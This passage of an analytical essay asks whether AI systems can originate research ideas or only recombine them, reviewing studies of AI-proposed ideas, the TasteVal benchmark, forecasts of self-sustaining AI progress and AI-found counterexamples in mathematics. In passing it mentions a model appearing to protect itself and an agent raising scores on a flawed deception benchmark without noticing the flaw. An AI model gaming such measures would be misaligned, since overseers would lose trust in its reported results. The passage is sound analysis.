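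Transformation changes the rules themselves, so that people can think things they could not think before. Chemists once assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, which ruled out rings. When Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene was a ring, he dropped that rule and opened up a new branch of chemistry. The idea of superposition may have done something similar for the study of how neural networks work inside. A researcher who assumes that each unit stands for one thing cannot make sense of a unit that responds both to text and to dogs' faces. Superposition replaces that assumption with the idea that a network can spread many features over the same units.

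Boden admits that the line between exploring and transforming is not sharp, because even a trivial rule change allows something that was impossible before. Google DeepMind's change to debate, which lets a debater attach probabilities to claims instead of pointing to the false one, could be called a tweak or a transformation. In a comment on the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), the AI researcher Alan Bundy argues that changing the rules is also a kind of exploring. Rugby players explore what the rules allow, and when the sport's governing board changes those rules, it explores a space of possible rules, guided by safety and the spectators' enjoyment. Bundy thinks the hard part is building that higher-level space, which a programmer has usually done for the computer.

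Boden expected combination to be the hardest of the three for computers, although it is the easiest for people. A program can produce endless new pairings, but to recognise the few good ones it needs the huge store of associations that an adult builds up over a lifetime. No program had such a store in 2009. Language models now have something like it, so her reason for expecting computers to be weak at combination largely no longer applies.

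### Research as recombination

Some economists treat all innovation as combination. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compares the production of ideas to an agricultural station that crosses existing plants to get better varieties. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* explains that in this model, two existing ideas or technologies may yield a new one if someone puts in enough research and gets lucky. The new idea can then be combined with others, so the number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of ideas. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is people's ability to turn so many possible ideas into usable ones. The economist Charles Jones builds on this and treats the number of possible combinations as practically infinite.

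A set of 1,000 ideas contains 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs and 1,000 × 999 × 998 / 6 = 166,167,000 triples. A researcher who examined one pair every working day would need almost 2,000 years for the pairs alone.

A computer can examine the triples much faster, but speed doesn't help it choose which ones to pursue. Suppose one triple in 10,000 is worth pursuing, which makes about 16,600 good ones. A judge that recognises every good triple and wrongly approves only 1% of the bad ones will also approve about 1.66 million bad ones, so about 99% of its recommendations will be bad. For half of its recommendations to be good, it could wrongly approve only about one bad triple in 10,000. Very few human referees are that accurate, and the job is harder when testing an idea takes weeks.

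Weitzman's model assumes that new ideas come from old ones, so it can't be evidence that they do. The largest body of evidence comes from citations. Uzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, examined 17.9 million papers from all fields of science. For every pair of works in a paper's reference list, they noted which two journals the works came from. They estimated how often each pair of journals would occur by chance by shuffling the citations among papers, while keeping the number of citations to and from each paper the same. Each pair of journals then got a score, which was positive if the pair was more common than chance, and so conventional, and negative if it was less common, and so unusual. In 1980, for example, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* scored 21.55 with *Experientia* and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

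Each paper then got two labels. Its overall conventionality was high if its median score was in the upper half of all papers, and low otherwise. It counted as having unusual pairings if its tenth-percentile score was below zero. The table shows how many papers in 100 became "hits", meaning they were among the 5% most cited over eight years.

| | With unusual pairings | Without |
|---|---|---|
| More conventional overall | 9.11 | 5.82 |
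| Less conventional overall | 5.33 | 2.05 |

The most successful papers added a few unusual pairings to a very conventional base. Teams of three or more included such pairings in about half of their papers and single authors in 36%, perhaps because one person rarely knows several fields well. Language models are less limited in this way, which is a reason for optimism about automating novel research.

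But the study cannot show that research is mostly recombination. It measures pairs of journals cited together, and there is no earlier paper to cite for a new concept. Uzzi and colleagues mention that Newton presented his laws of gravitation in accepted geometry, although his newly developed calculus was important in finding them. A reference list for the *Principia* would have looked highly conventional and left out the calculus. Citation counts also measure attention, which is a rough guide to a paper's value.

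### Searching the combinations

In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) looked for combinations of three ideas that fit together but that nobody was about to propose. They had a model break 16,068 papers about language models into short statements of method, then grouped these into 273 recurring "idea atoms", which make 3,353,896 possible triples. They trained one small network to score whether a set of atoms would fit together in a paper, and another to score whether any group of existing researchers was likely to think of it.

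To see whether the scores could pick out future research, Artiles and colleagues rebuilt everything from papers published before 2025, which gave 191 atoms and 1,143,135 triples. They compared the 10,000 triples whose atoms fitted together best with the 2,424 triples that appeared in papers from 2025. The top 10,000 included 762 of the 2025 triples, about 36 times as many as expected by chance. However, only 29 of the 762 were "strictly novel", meaning that the three atoms had never occurred together in an earlier paper, compared with 12 expected by chance. Giving some weight to how unlikely researchers were to think of a triple raised the number to 40, out of 1,411 strictly novel triples that year.

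The method was good at predicting further work on familiar combinations but only somewhat better than chance at predicting new ones. It could not have predicted an invention, because it described the papers of 2025 using only atoms from earlier years. Artiles and colleagues acknowledge that their system can only recombine concepts already in the literature.

Language models that chose their own triples kept to familiar topics. When Claude Opus 4.7 picked 300 triples in separate calls, they were about as varied as 57 wholly different ideas, while the search's triples were as varied as 225. Claude's ideas also drifted toward interpretability, the study of networks' inner workings, as an automated system developed them. Two of ten ideas were about interpretability at the start, but eight of the ten final reports were. A research agent that drifts like this could neglect areas of alignment with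 less published work.

Choosing between ideas by reading alone also seems difficult. Ten people with postgraduate degrees gave the search's ideas and Claude's an average rating of 4.03, compared with 3.75 for ideas that a model had written up from random triples. Each method had only ten ideas, so these differences mean little. The gap was clearer after the automated system had run experiments on the ideas, when an AI judge ranked the reports from random triples well below the rest. Experiments may therefore supply part of the judgement needed under the combinatorial argument, at least where an idea takes few resources to test.

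### What models are said to lack

In February 2025 the AI researcher Cole Wyeth claimed that language models had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science", though he accepted that they could solve unfamiliar problems by standard methods. Abram Demski, who works on AI safety, asked for counterexamples and offered one he had heard second-hand. A chemist stuck on a synthesis asked a model for help and got a probable explanation of the problem and a different set-up to try. The new set-up worked, and the chemist could not find the idea anywhere else. The story is weak evidence, because people repeat such successes and forget the suggestions that failed.

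Wyeth replied that a proof of any open conjecture would count, provided nobody had made up the conjecture for the purpose. AI systems have since proved several, so his claim no longer holds by that standard. But he also described the standard as "conceptual knowledge production", which is different, because a proof can settle a famous question by combining known techniques in a new order, without introducing a new concept.

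Tsvi Benson-Tilsen stresses this difference in a written debate with Demski, *Do confident short timelines make sense?* He asks whether a mind originated its ideas or copied them. He says a child largely works out for herself what a chair is and then learns the word for it, whereas a language model takes over a concept people have already formed. An AI system could therefore perform more and more tasks without getting much better at originating concepts.

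He also gives a reason why training on text might not teach this. Mathematicians publish their results and leave out most of the false starts and half-formed ideas that led to them. On this view, the process of discovery lies outside the training data. This is a better version of the sceptic's third step, because it explains why a model that was trained on every paper might still be unable to write the next one.

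Demski replied that models are "a little bit creative". In one experiment he cites, researchers trained a model only on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities, and the model could then identify the city as Paris. Benson-Tilsen answered that this only attaches a new label to a concept the model already had, which seems right. Demski's other replies are stronger. He expects that a system that could work out everything that follows from existing knowledge would be very powerful even without this kind of creativity. He also points to reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own false starts and learns from them, so it depends less on written records of people's false starts. But this kind of training needs a way to grade the attempts, and nobody has a way to grade a new account of deception.

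The essayist Gwern Branwen suggests a different gap in *LLM Daydreaming*. People go on thinking when they have no task, and an idea sometimes comes to them about something they had put aside years ago. A language model works only when someone prompts it, and it doesn't learn from what it has just thought. Gwern proposes a loop to make up for this:

1. The system picks two concepts from its memory at random.
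2. A model looks for a link between them that isn't obvious.
3. Another model scores the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. The system stores the good results, which can then take part in later pairs.

Gwern thinks pairs may be enough, because a system can treat a useful pair as a single item and combine it with a third idea. With 1,000 ideas, a system could check every pair, store the best 1,000 pairs, and try each with the other 998 ideas. That would take about 1.5 million checks, less than 1% of the number of triples. The system would miss any good triple in which no two ideas are interesting together, but Gwern guesses these are too rare to matter. Almost all the work would still be wasted, and he estimates the extra cost at up to 20 times that of ordinary use.

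If Gwern is right, that does little to support the sceptic, because the loop is a harness around an ordinary model, and developers can supply what is missing without a new kind of network. The loop also works purely by combining ideas, which is how the optimist thinks research works. Its weak point is the model that scores the results. By the earlier arithmetic, even a small rate of false approvals would fill the memory with bad ideas, and later ideas would build on them.

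### Systematicity and new concepts

Systematicity is an ability to recombine, so networks that lacked it would do badly even at the kind of research the optimist describes. Willkomm and colleagues found failures on chained rules, which are a reason to take this possibility seriously, although larger models with tools do much better.

However, the debate does not support the sceptic's case about invention. A classical architecture has no account of where a new basic symbol would come from, and Fodor denied that anyone could learn a basic concept. He thought that people learn a concept by forming a hypothesis about what it applies to and testing it. To learn the concept of green, a learner would have to guess that the word applies to green things, which she could do only if she could already think of things as green. In his view, people can build complex concepts, such as "unmarried man", from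 simpler ones, but they must have the simplest ones from the start.

Few philosophers accept all of Fodor's view, but the sceptic has a problem whether or not it is right. If it is right, Kekulé only recombined concepts he already had, and human science has never needed more than recombination. If it is wrong, the sceptic needs another theory of how people form new concepts and a reason why networks can't do the same.

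Connectionists have at least the beginning of a theory of how a system can acquire new concepts. Training changes a network's weights, and the network can come to respond to patterns that no part of it picked out before. This doesn't amount to a new scientific concept, which other people must be able to use and test. These changes also happen during training, whereas most models' weights stay fixed while they work. A research agent would therefore have to build a new concept from words it already has, in its notes and chain of thought. Scientists also use existing words to explain new concepts to their colleagues.

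### A test for invention

The optimist can define "recombination" so broadly that all research counts. Benzene's structure combines the idea of a ring with the idea of a molecule, and every proof combines axioms with rules of inference. But under this definition, the optimist can't rely on the claim that networks recombine well, because experiments have tested it only on far simpler combinations. A sceptic can make a similar mistake by denying that anything an AI system produces is new because each part of it has a precedent.

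Both sides can avoid this by agreeing on the terms before they look at a result:

1. Choose a date and have specialists list the ideas their field was using by then, in the detail they would use with one another.
2. Describe the result with ideas from the list, each used essentially as it was.
3. Give the description to a specialist who has not seen the result. If she can rebuild it, it is a recombination.
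4. If she can't, look for a definition, rule or construction that is missing from the list and without which the result fails. That part is an invention.
5. Check whether the system could have met that part in its training data or its instructions, in which case it copied it.

By this test, reinforcement learning from human feedback is probably a recombination. It is less clear whether the new form of debate is one too. A specialist told only to add probabilities to debate might not think of the rule that makes the dishonest debater say which probability is unreasonable, and in that case the rule would be a small invention.

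The verdict depends on how detailed the list is. If the list includes every device in the literature, many inventions will count as recombinations, so two results are comparable only when they are judged against the same list. A result can also pass step 4 without being valuable, since a useless definition can be as new as a good one.

The test applies only to finished results, such as alignment's past successes or the discoveries AI systems have made so far, so it can't show how much invention alignment still needs.

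## Studies of ideas and experiments proposed by AI

Researchers can evaluate AI systems' research ideas without waiting for finished discoveries. Experts can rate the ideas, or someone can carry them out. Two studies used these methods on the same pool of ideas and got different results.

### Ideas before and after the work

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared ideas from 49 language-technology researchers with ideas from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model that year. Both proposed new ways of prompting a language model, on the same seven topics, because such projects need few resources. The agent wrote 4,000 ideas per topic, removed near-duplicates, and ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs. A language model then rewrote every proposal in one style to hide its origin, and 79 researchers rated the proposals from 1 to 10.

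The AI ideas scored significantly higher for novelty than the human ideas (5.64 versus 4.84), but feasibility and overall quality did not differ significantly. The researchers probably did not submit their best ideas, since 37 of the 49 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked that idea only in the top 43% of ideas they had worked on. Only about 200 of the AI agent's 4,000 ideas per topic were distinct, so running it for longer mostly produced repeats.

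In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly gave each of 43 researchers one idea to carry out, without saying where it came from. 24 of the ideas came from the AI and 19 from people. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments, and each wrote a short paper. Another 58 researchers reviewed the papers, also without knowing the source of the ideas. The table shows the average scores from both rounds.

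| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas had higher final scores on every measure, but with only 43 projects these differences are not significant. Counting each of the 181 reviews separately makes them significant on every measure except novelty, but reviews of the same project are not independent.

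Reviewers of proposals had to guess whether a method would work and often assumed it would, whereas reviewers of papers could see when a method barely beat a simple alternative or needed a lot of computing. Six of the AI proposals had also promised evaluations by people, such as native speakers, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving out those six did not change the result. The agent's ranking may also have contributed, because it picked the ideas that looked best as proposals from among many.

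The fall in novelty scores is odd, because trying an idea doesn't make it less new. At least one of the two rounds of rating must have measured something besides novelty, such as how impressive the write-up was. The scores are out of date, since the model is from June 2024, and they cover only ideas about prompting. But the gap between the two rounds is a reason to be wary of any study that rates ideas without trying them.

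When experiments require few resources, an AI system can test its own ideas. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* describes a system that runs AI-generated ideas as experiments on training language models and learns from the results. Within ten rounds of search, it found training methods that substantially beat standard ones. Reinforcement learning from the same kind of feedback worked less well. Models trained this way settled on safe, simple ideas, which raised the average quality of their ideas but not that of the best one.

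### Hypotheses about scientists' own puzzles

Experiments in much of science take months, so ratings are often the only evidence available. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate AI-generated hypotheses about problems they had worked on themselves. From each of 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, a model extracted the puzzle the authors had tackled and its background, leaving out their hypotheses. Then 26 language models proposed their own. Each participating author rated five of these on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and the author's own willingness to pursue them. In the December 2026 version, 6,749 scientists took part and 5,259 of them gave usable ratings.

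The models rarely proposed that an expected effect is absent (a null hypothesis), for example that a popular teaching method makes no difference to exam results. Authors proposed null hypotheses in only 0.8% of papers, but every model proposed them far less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors had proposed one, none of the 26 models did. Longer extracts from the papers and access to web search did not raise the models to the authors' rate. Bao and colleagues suspect that the training data is partly responsible, because scientists publish few null results and rarely write down what they know about failed approaches. They also acknowledge that authors had experience and preliminary results that the models lacked.

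This habit would be a handicap in alignment research, where the suspected effect or motive often does not exist. A fix may have no effect outside the test that inspired it. A model that seems to be protecting itself may only be following ambiguous instructions, as in the case Shah and Farquhar mention. A researcher who never proposes such dull explanations will not design the experiments that would confirm them.

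The models did better on variety. Those that answer without reasoning first tended to propose the same few hypotheses, but reasoning models' hypotheses were as varied as the authors' own. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compared whole research ideas and found that the models' ideas clustered around particular kinds of opportunity, while those in human papers ranged more widely. The two results may be compatible. Bao and colleagues supplied a specific puzzle each time, which already forces some variety. The other study worked from earlier papers that had probably inspired the human work, which leaves more of the direction to the model. Similarly, Claude drifted towards interpretability in the study by Artiles and colleagues when it could choose its own topics.

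People may narrow the range of ideas further when they choose from a model's list. The scientists' willingness to pursue a hypothesis depended more than twice as strongly on how probable they thought it was as on how novel they thought it was. They also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own work. Highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue the AI hypotheses, although they rated the hypotheses no lower than other scientists did. All the scientists knew that the hypotheses came from AI, so some of this reluctance may be a reaction to the source.

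### Why judgements of novelty are unreliable

People don't agree much about research ideas they have only read. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two groups and checked whether both groups ranked the same ideas best and worst. Agreement was 56.1%, compared with 50% expected by chance. By the same measure, agreement was 71.9% among reviewers at a large machine learning conference, who read full papers with results.

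A developer who wants to screen thousands of ideas will probably use a language model as the judge, but language models are worse at this than human reviewers. In the first of the studies by Si and colleagues, the best one agreed with the human reviewers 53.3% of the time. Bao and colleagues found that no model's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35, so one set of ratings accounts for at most about 12% of the variation in the other (0.35² ≈ 0.12). The models rated nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale, whereas the scientists gave weak ideas low scores. The models also favoured AI hypotheses. DeepSeek R1 gave them an average novelty score of 7.30, compared with 6.20 for the authors' own hypotheses, and the experts' ratings do not support this preference.

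Training on expert ratings helps a model predict which ideas experts will find novel. When Bao and colleagues trained a small model on the scientists' preferences, it picked the hypothesis a biologist had rated more novel 69% of the time. For comparison, though on a different task, independent conference reviewers agreed 61% of the time about which of two papers was better. A model trained on scientists' preferences also learns their current tastes, including any that the field will later abandon.

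Small changes of wording can reverse an untrained AI judge's verdict. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) gave six models pairs of ideas. One idea in each pair came from a conference paper whose reviewers had agreed that it was original, and the other came from an older language model in a single attempt. One prompt said that reviewers had found only one of the ideas novel and asked which one. A second prompt asked which idea was novel without mentioning reviewers. GPT-5.4 changed its answer between prompts on 55.8% of the pairs, and it did worse than chance with the second prompt. To check the labels, a computer science professor judged 30 of the pairs without knowing the sources. The professor chose the human idea every time, including in the 25 pairs that the strongest model had got wrong.

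Access to the literature helped less than one might expect. In one case, a judge without it correctly said that an idea joining two concepts was novel. After seeing papers on each concept separately, the judge dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". The papers were relevant, but they couldn't settle whether a new combination counts as novel, because that depends on the standard used. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) makes the standard explicit with a five-point scale, on which a new combination of known approaches earns a 3 and an idea needs some aspect absent from earlier work to earn a 4. Even so, when language models scored 1,381 ideas that conference reviewers had already scored, they gave reasons much like the reviewers' but different scores.

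*Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) measures how much help a model needs to reach an idea that researchers later published, which avoids the question of novelty. The model asks multiple-choice questions, such as which topic the idea concerns, and gives each possible answer a probability. A second model, which has a summary of the published paper, chooses the answers. An answer with probability p counts as −log₂ p bits of help, so one with a probability of 1/8 counts as 3 bits. If the model needs K bits on average, its chance of reaching the same idea without help is at least 2⁻ᴷ.

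On 87 papers from May to September 2026, the median for Fable 5.1 was 69.9 bits, which guarantees a chance of at least about one in 10²¹ of producing a particular paper's idea. The actual chance could be higher, and a good researcher would also be very unlikely to hit on one named paper among all those she might write. Wen and colleagues therefore use the number of bits to compare models and warn against treating it as a threshold for doing research. They still need a language model to judge whether the final idea matches the paper, though this is probably easier than judging whether an idea is new.

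### TasteVal

Another way to avoid rating ideas is to measure what they achieve. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Its benchmark gives the AI the problem and measures the other two abilities. The eight private tasks in AI research include selecting training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn published one example task that they didn't use in the benchmark. The aim is to choose 500 million tokens (pieces of words) from a messy pool of about 5 billion in nine languages, so that a small model trained on them predicts good text in all nine.

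Each attempt works as follows:

1. The researcher, who may be a model or a person, reads the task and describes an experiment in words.
2. A coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results without interpreting them.
3. The researcher studies the report, including a score on validation data, and designs the next experiment.
4. The attempt ends when the experiments have used 40 hours on one H100, a chip for training AI, or after 120 hours in all.
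5. The final score comes from test data that the researcher never sees.

Since the same agent does all the programming, differences in the scores should reflect the choice of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid the experts to read about the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting, and did not let them use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

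The main measure is the compute multiplier, which compares how much computing two researchers need to reach the same score. If the expert finishes after 40 hours with a score that the model reached after 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model instead finishes after 40 hours with a score that the expert passed after 10, its multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn average these ratios over runs and tasks. They compare old and new models through intermediate reference points because a direct comparison with experts is uninformative for very weak models. The table also gives the final result on a scale where a naive solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1.

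| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Best expert on each task | 1 | 1 |

Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing as the best expert, at about a thirtieth of the cost ($282 per run, against an average of $9,123 for the experts), but its final results were only 14% better. Scores usually rise quickly at first and then level off, so a small lead at the end can correspond to many hours of computing. Saving those hours would matter to a laboratory short of chips, but would matter less to one that needs a much better solution.

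The experts were still better at telling a real improvement from chance. The strongest of them began by repeating a run to see how much the score varied, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than this variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Like the shortage of null hypotheses, this makes it easier to find an effect where there is none. An alignment researcher who worked this way could report a fix that only appeared to work by chance.

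### Tuned, Composed, Modified and Invented

Jaffe and Sherburn also sorted the submissions into four classes by novelty. The examples here apply the classes to the nine-language task.

- **Tuned:** the submission follows an existing recipe. For example, the researcher tries several learning rates.
- **Composed:** it joins published components in a new way, each used essentially as published, such as a known quality filter and a known method of balancing languages.
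- **Modified:** it changes the structure of at least one borrowed component. The filter might now score each paragraph in the light of its neighbours.
- **Invented:** at least one structural component does not exist in the literature, such as a principle for selecting text that nobody has described.

Composed submissions are recombinations, and Invented ones are inventions. Modified submissions lie between them, and a generous reader might count some as small inventions.

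Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5.0, with access to the web, label 540 submissions, 30 from each of 18 models. It labeled none as Invented. In runs with a compute multiplier below 0.5, most submissions were Tuned, and in better runs most were Composed. No model before GPT-5.6 Sol had more than one Modified submission out of 30. The experts' submissions were 20% Tuned, 72% Composed and 8% Modified, and none was Invented. A search through about 1,600 experiments from the best runs, including failed and rejected ones, also found no inventions.

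A language model assigned these labels, and it may miss a new component because it resembles a published one. If the 540 submissions were independent, finding no inventions would make a true rate above about 0.6% unlikely. But with only 24 experts, finding none is compatible with a rate of up to about 12%, so the experts could be inventing far more often than the models without this study detecting it.

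On these tasks, the best experts succeeded by combining known methods, without inventing anything, and the best models outdid them in the same way, as optimists about automation would predict. Sceptics can reply that nobody has seen these models invent. But combining known methods is a sensible strategy for anyone with 40 hours of computing and a clear score to raise, so the lack of inventions may reflect the tasks as much as the researchers.

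### Hiding the score

In real research, people often have to work out how to measure progress. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore made versions of four tasks in which the researcher is told that a hidden score exists but not how the scoring works, and receives no validation data. On these tasks, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057.

Roughly halving the multiplier would be a large loss, but four tasks are too few to establish it. Opus 5 kept between 19% and 104% of its multiplier (95% interval), so the drop is not statistically significant. The experts never attempted these versions and might have lost just as much.

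Both models instead built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on training data it had set aside, and the results often predicted the hidden score poorly. Opus 5 often looked for public data similar to what it guessed was in the hidden test. Most alignment research involves choosing a good substitute for an unknown measure, and the newer model did this more sensibly. However, it was still guessing at a score that somebody else had defined.

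### The forecast from TasteVal

The compute multiplier of leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, and has doubled every 3.0 months since then (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). Jaffe and Sherburn calculate what this would mean for two existing models of AI progress and call the results naive extrapolations.

They first restate the trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The multiplier has recently doubled with every 4.6 points on this index. The AI Futures Model, with forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, had assumed that research taste doubles about every 8 points. Replacing 8 with 4.6 raises the probability of a "taste-only singularity" from 51% to 88%. In this scenario, improvements in taste alone make each doubling of AI's contribution to research arrive faster than the last. The change also moves the median date for superintelligence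 from mid-2030 to late 2028.

The second model, by the economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues, estimates when better AI would speed up research enough to make progress self-sustaining. Their estimate, which left out research taste, fell short of this point. A doubling every 4.6 points makes experimental computing about 16% more productive per point (2^(1/4.6) ≈ 1.16). Adding this effect makes progress self-sustaining for most of the values that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible, but only if AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If people still receive a third of the spending, progress is self-sustaining only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

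Both calculations assume that a trend from eight small tasks with quick, clean scores carries over to the largest training runs. The first also assumes that the recent pace will continue and that the untested parts of research taste improve just as fast. The choice of measure also matters, because the quality of the models' final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no significant acceleration.

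Jaffe and Sherburn warn that the gains so far have come from "shallow and moderate optimization", meaning better tuning and moderately difficult adaptation of known methods. Progress may slow if further gains require novel ideas. Their classification gives some support to this warning, because it contains no example of a model supplying a novel idea. However, Modified submissions have become more common in recent models, so models may not run out of useful changes soon.

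### Who chooses the problem

Si and colleagues chose the topics, Bao and colleagues took their puzzles from published papers, and Jaffe and Sherburn decided what would count as a better score. In each case, people had already judged the problem worth working on. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't measure the ability to choose problems, and say that if this ability improves more slowly than the abilities they do measure, their forecasts are upper bounds.

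The omission is hard to fix because it may take years to find out whether a question was worth asking, whereas an experiment can show within hours whether a training method works. Experts could rate questions sooner, but reviewers barely agree about single proposals, and Bao and colleagues found that scientists tend to favour what is probable and familiar. A benchmark built on such ratings might penalise an AI system for choosing a neglected problem that later turned out to be important.

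For now, people can choose the problems and leave the experiments to agents. OpenAI already divides the work in roughly this way, and the TasteVal results suggest that agents can run experiments well when progress has a clear score. But this relies heavily on people choosing the right score. If they chose a flawed benchmark for deception, an agent as efficient as Opus 5.5 might raise the score on it with less than half the compute that the best expert would need. The TasteVal results are not evidence that the agent would notice the flaw sooner than the expert.

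## Discoveries made with AI in mathematics and computing

Jaffe and Sherburn's models may not have invented anything because their tasks did not require invention. Famous open problems are a harder test, since experts have often tried the known methods on them for decades. Copying is also easier to rule out, because an open problem has no published answer.

In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* described AI as useful to mathematicians but counted no single result as a "world-beating breakthrough". By the end of November, AI systems had settled some of the best-known conjectures in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

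### Two conjectures that AI disproved

The unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946, is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with a spacing of one unit, most points have four partners at that distance, which makes about 2n pairs because each pair involves two points. A finer grid can give more pairs. If the spacing is a fifth of a unit, a point has four partners five steps away in a straight line and eight more that are three steps away in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². With 12 partners per point, a large grid has almost 6n pairs. Still finer grids give more, but the number of partners grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could give substantially more pairs than these grids.

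In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this conjecture, during a routine evaluation according to The Algorithmic Bridge. A commenter in tedsanders's forum thread *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry* copied the exact result from OpenAI's announcement: for infinitely many values of n, some arrangement of n points has at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The model's proof gave no value for δ. If δ were 0.01, multiplying the number of points by 10¹⁰⁰ would multiply the partners per point by ten. The effect could be tiny for any practical number of points, but the growth is still faster than Erdős thought possible.

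The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that others substantially improved the result within weeks, and that the model brought in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. If the model used those ideas essentially unchanged, the proof is a recombination of the kind that Uzzi and colleagues found in many highly cited papers, though still an impressive one. The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026), called it the first autonomous AI result he found exciting in itself.

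The second conjecture concerns maps that turn three numbers into three others using polynomials, which are formulas built from addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks a small region. If the determinant is never zero, one can undo the map near any point. The Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, held that one can then undo the whole map with polynomials. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. Writing u for 1 + xy, the map is

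F(x, y, z) = (u³z + y²u(3u + 1), y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(3u + 1), 2x − 3x²y − x³z).

Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, so the conjecture implies that no two points can have the same result. But the point (0, 0, −1/4) gives (−1/4, 0, 0), and so does (1, −3/2, 13/2). For the second point, u = −1/2 and 3u + 1 = −1/2, and the three coordinates are:

- −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

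The mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) why a brute-force search was unlikely to find this map. Three polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients to adjust, but about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant have to vanish.

Tao also retells a later explanation that makes the map much less mysterious. A cubic polynomial with three different linear factors, L₁L₂L₃, is the product of a linear and a quadratic polynomial in three ways: L₁ times L₂L₃, L₂ times L₁L₃, or L₃ times L₁L₂. The cubic alone does not determine which product it came from. But a small change to the cubic moves each factor only slightly, so someone who starts with one of the three products can keep track of it. One can therefore undo multiplication locally but not globally. Restricting multiplication to a suitable three-dimensional set of products gives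 a counterexample, since this set is ordinary three-dimensional space in other coordinates. Tao verified this last step by calculation and has no completely satisfactory geometric reason for it.

The human contribution to the discovery is harder to determine. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that Alpöge's announcement credits the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Fable with work leading to the map. In The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*, the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki cautions that it was not a one-line prompt and that such a search takes real insight. Other people quickly built on the result. Gao (2026) reports in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* that one mathematician published an infinite family of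 counterexamples the next day, and another had a geometric explanation by the fourth day. Gao also worked out examples in four and five dimensions.

In hindsight the counterexample looks like a recombination, because a specialist could rebuild it from polynomial multiplication and a hint about which set to use. But nobody had thought of that combination in 87 years, and the model may have found the counterexample in a different way.

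### A new code for unique games

The best candidate for an invention is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, proposed by the computer scientist Subhash Khot. Suppose a group of people must split into two teams so that as many friendships as possible run between the teams. Finding the best split is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a huge range of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A standard method guarantees a split with about 88% of the largest possible number of friendships between the teams. The conjecture implies that improving even slightly on the standard method's guarantee is NP-hard, for this and many other optimisation problems.

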